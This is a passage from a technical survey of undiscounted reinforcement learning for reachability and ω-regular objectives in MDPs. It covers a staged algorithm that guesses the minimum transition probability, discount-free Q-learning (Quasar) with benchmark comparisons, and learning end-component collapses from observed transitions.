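This algorithm needs the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. A designer who has the graph can also use the small version of the 2024 reward machine, which adds only one state to the automaton. Together, the two results give a way to learn every ω-regular goal without discounting. However, the designer can also use the graph to find the accepting end components directly, which leaves only the reachability problem. Yu and Heidt write that exploration could in principle replace the known graph, but they leave this to future work.

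### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues work on reachability without using rewards. Their algorithm guesses the minimum transition probability p_min, which the PAC algorithm of Ashok and colleagues takes as given. In stage k, it sets the guess pₖ, permitted error εₖ and failure probability δₖ all to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates the environment Nₖ times, collapses the end components it has found, and computes lower and upper bounds on the success probability as Ashok and colleagues do. Finally, it outputs the best policy for the partial model it has learned.

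The guess for p_min determines when the algorithm accepts a set of states as an end component. Consider *slow* with q = 0.001. In stage 5 the guess is 1/32, and if the whole failure probability goes into this one test, 110 tries without an exit are enough. This happens with probability about 0.9, and the algorithm then concludes that *slow* never leads to an exit and chooses *fast*. In stage 10 the guess is 1/1024, which is below the true p_min. The test then requires about 7,100 tries, and the probability that none of them reaches the goal is below 0.001. The algorithm keeps its counts from stage to stage but recomputes the bounds, so earlier mistakes don't last.

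Three theorems lead to the guarantee.

1. Once pₖ is at most p_min, some number of simulations Nₖ makes the policy εₖ-optimal with probability at least 1 − δₖ (Theorem 3.1).
2. Let ε_diff be the gap in success probability between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best. Once εₖ is also below ε_diff, an εₖ-optimal policy must be exactly optimal, so the stage produces an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δₖ (Theorem 3.2).
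3. The failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to 1. So with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy is optimal (Theorem 3.3).

The structure is the same as in Algorithm 1, with pₖ in place of γₖ. The required number of simulations can be very large. The proof uses (μ · pₖ/|A|)^|S| as a lower bound on the probability that one simulation includes a given transition, where μ is the share of random actions. For 10 states, 4 actions, μ = 1 and stage 4, the bound is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

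Theorem 16 of Le and colleagues states that from some round on the policies are exactly optimal for the limit average and therefore, by the translation, for the goal. Palasamudram and colleagues misread this result as showing only that the policies' values approach the optimum, and so describe their own guarantee as stronger. The distinction hardly matters for these two algorithms, because both choose among finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. If the values of the chosen policies approach the optimum, they must eventually equal it.

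The later paper does say more about when the last mistake can happen. If every transition probability is a fraction, let D be the largest common denominator that any single action needs. By Theorem 4.1, two deterministic memoryless policies either have the same success probabilities from every state or differ by at least

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|)

where the difference is the sum over all states. The proof writes each success probability as a ratio of two determinants of integer matrices and bounds the denominator. Two different fractions with bounded denominators cannot be arbitrarily close.

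The bound is very conservative. With q = 0.001, *fast* and *slow* have three states, two actions and D = 1,000. The bound is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴², and εₖ falls below it only in stage 138. The actual gap is 0.5 and p_min is 0.001, so the conditions of the first two theorems hold from stage 10.

Palasamudram and colleagues tested an implementation with some practical adjustments on nine models from a standard collection for verification tools, running ten trials of up to 36 hours on each. The policy's success probability stopped changing at a median stage of 2 and a mean of 2.3. The bounds took far longer to converge, and on a model of the dining philosophers problem, in which processes compete for shared resources, they began to do so only around stage 16. The algorithm may therefore find an optimal policy long before it can show that the policy is nearly optimal. A later paper on the same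 nine models suggests that it is often impossible to choose a bad policy in them, which would limit what these results show about the algorithm's ability to find good ones.

### Q-learning without a discount factor

That paper is by Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. Their algorithm, Quasar, stores one number q for each action in each state and no transition estimates. This takes memory proportional to |S| · |A|, whereas a full table of transition estimates takes |S|² · |A|. Target states have the fixed value 1 and all other terminal states, where the run also ends, have the fixed value 0. After each step, the learner moves q a little towards the highest value in the next state:

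q ← q + α · (max q′ − q)

This is Q-learning with γ = 1. It can fail, as in the example of Hahn and colleagues where the estimated value of an idle action stays too high forever. Chang and Bansal exclude such cases by assuming that no end component contains a non-terminal state. The agent then reaches a terminal state with probability 1, whatever it does.

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on discounting, which makes each exact update shrink the largest error by a factor of γ. Chang and Bansal instead use the time until the run ends. Let T(s) be the expected number of steps from s to a terminal state under the policy that delays the end the longest. T(s) is finite by their assumption, and they measure the error at s relative to it.

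1. Suppose the error in every state s is at most e · T(s) for some number e.
2. After an exact update, the error of action a in state s is at most e times the expected value of T(s′), where s′ is the next state.
3. Taking a uses up one step, so the expected value of T(s′) is at most T(s) − 1.
4. The new error is therefore at most e · (T(s) − 1). Relative to T(s), it has shrunk by a factor of at most

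β = 1 − 1/T_max

where T_max is the largest T(s).

For *fast* and *slow* with q = 0.001, T_max is 1,000 steps and β is 0.999. A discount factor of 0.999 would make the errors shrink at the same rate, but it would also lower the value of *slow* from 1 to about 0.5. The hitting time appears only in the proof, so it doesn't change the values and the learner doesn't need to know it.

Real updates use one sampled next state instead of the expected value. The sampling noise averages out if the learner tries every action infinitely often and the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate. The estimates then almost surely converge to the true success probabilities (Theorem 2), so the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate is exactly optimal from some time on (Corollary 3). The agent's behaviour while learning does not become optimal, because the agent keeps trying random actions.

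Chang and Bansal tested two versions. Quasar-Naive updates after every step. Quasar-BR waits until the episode ends and then makes the updates in reverse order, so a success at the end can immediately affect the estimate for the first state. A separate proof shows that the algorithm still converges when the updates are reversed. For six of the nine models, the table gives the median number of samples after which the error in the initial state's value stayed below 0.01. "Never" means that this did not happen within 36 hours.

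| Model | States | Best probability | Quasar-BR | Quasar-Naive | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 215 | never | never |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | never |
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | never |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 10 million | never | never |

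The staged algorithm comes from Palasamudram and colleagues. Its error in the table is the distance between the true value and the midpoint of its two bounds, so the table compares value estimates, not policy quality. The midpoint is a poor estimate while the bounds are far apart, even if the policy is already optimal.

Most of the models are also too easy to show whether a learner chooses well. Six of the nine have a best probability of 1. Chang and Bansal explain Quasar-BR's quick success on these six with a theorem that applies when every reachable terminal state is a target. If the six models meet that condition, every policy succeeds with certainty, because every run ends in a terminal state. A single successful episode then gives the right value, and having an optimal policy by stage 2 is not evidence that the learner chooses well. On zeroconf, an estimate of 0 is accurate enough before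 the learner has seen anything.

Only pacman and csma are left as real tests. Both offer few choices, since at most 54 states in pacman and 16 in csma have more than one action. But Quasar-BR learned the values of both, which is good evidence that reversing the updates helps. On firewire, where the target is at least 76 steps away, Quasar-Naive still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples.

### Collapsing end components without the transition graph

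Chang and Bansal argue that their assumption is a mild restriction, because collapsing each maximal end component into a single state turns any MDP into one of the required form. They did this for pacman, zeroconf and csma before learning began. A learner with only a simulator cannot do the same, because it has no list of the possible transitions. Chang and Bansal name handling arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

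Take *fast* and *slow* again, and suppose that q may be 0. If it is, *slow* keeps the agent in the starting state forever and forms an end component, which the learner should collapse. If q is positive, there is no end component. Both possible mistakes are costly:

- If the learner collapses when q is positive, it treats *slow* as worthless, chooses *fast* and gives up half of its success probability.
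- If it doesn't collapse when q is 0, the estimate for *slow* can never fall, because every use of *slow* moves it towards the higher of the two estimates. The estimate for *fast* tends to 0.5, but a few lucky tries of *fast* early on can lift the estimate for *slow* above 0.5 for good. The agent then prefers *slow* and waits forever.

No fixed number of samples can distinguish q = 0 from every positive q, so the learner can never verify that a collapse is correct. The same obstacle rules out PAC guarantees.

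In the limit, though, a learner can get the collapse right. It can keep a list of all transitions it has seen, recompute the end components whenever it sees a new transition, and reset after a fixed number of steps so that it can't get stuck. If the number of steps between resets is at least the number of states and the learner keeps choosing random actions, it tries every reachable action infinitely often. There are finitely many possible transitions, so with probability 1 all of them are on the list after a finite time. From then on the collapse is correct and never changes. The convergence proof of Chang and Bansal works for any initial estimates between 0 and 1, so estimates left over from a wrong collapse don't prevent convergence. The learner never estimates a probability, but its list can contain up to |S|² · |A| transitions, which in the worst case cancels the saving in memory.

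For general ω-regular goals, the learner also needs the list to compute which states it should reach. Palasamudram and colleagues and Chang and Bansal both write that an algorithm for reachability immediately gives one for all these goals, but the target is the set of states in accepting end components, which also depends on the unknown graph. The learner therefore has to recompute the target from the list, and the target is correct once the list is complete. Because the designer has to fix the rewards in advance, the 2024 reward machine records the same information inside its state and starts again from an empty set in every run. A learner that works without fixed rewards can keep one list for all its runs outside the state, which avoids the exponential growth.
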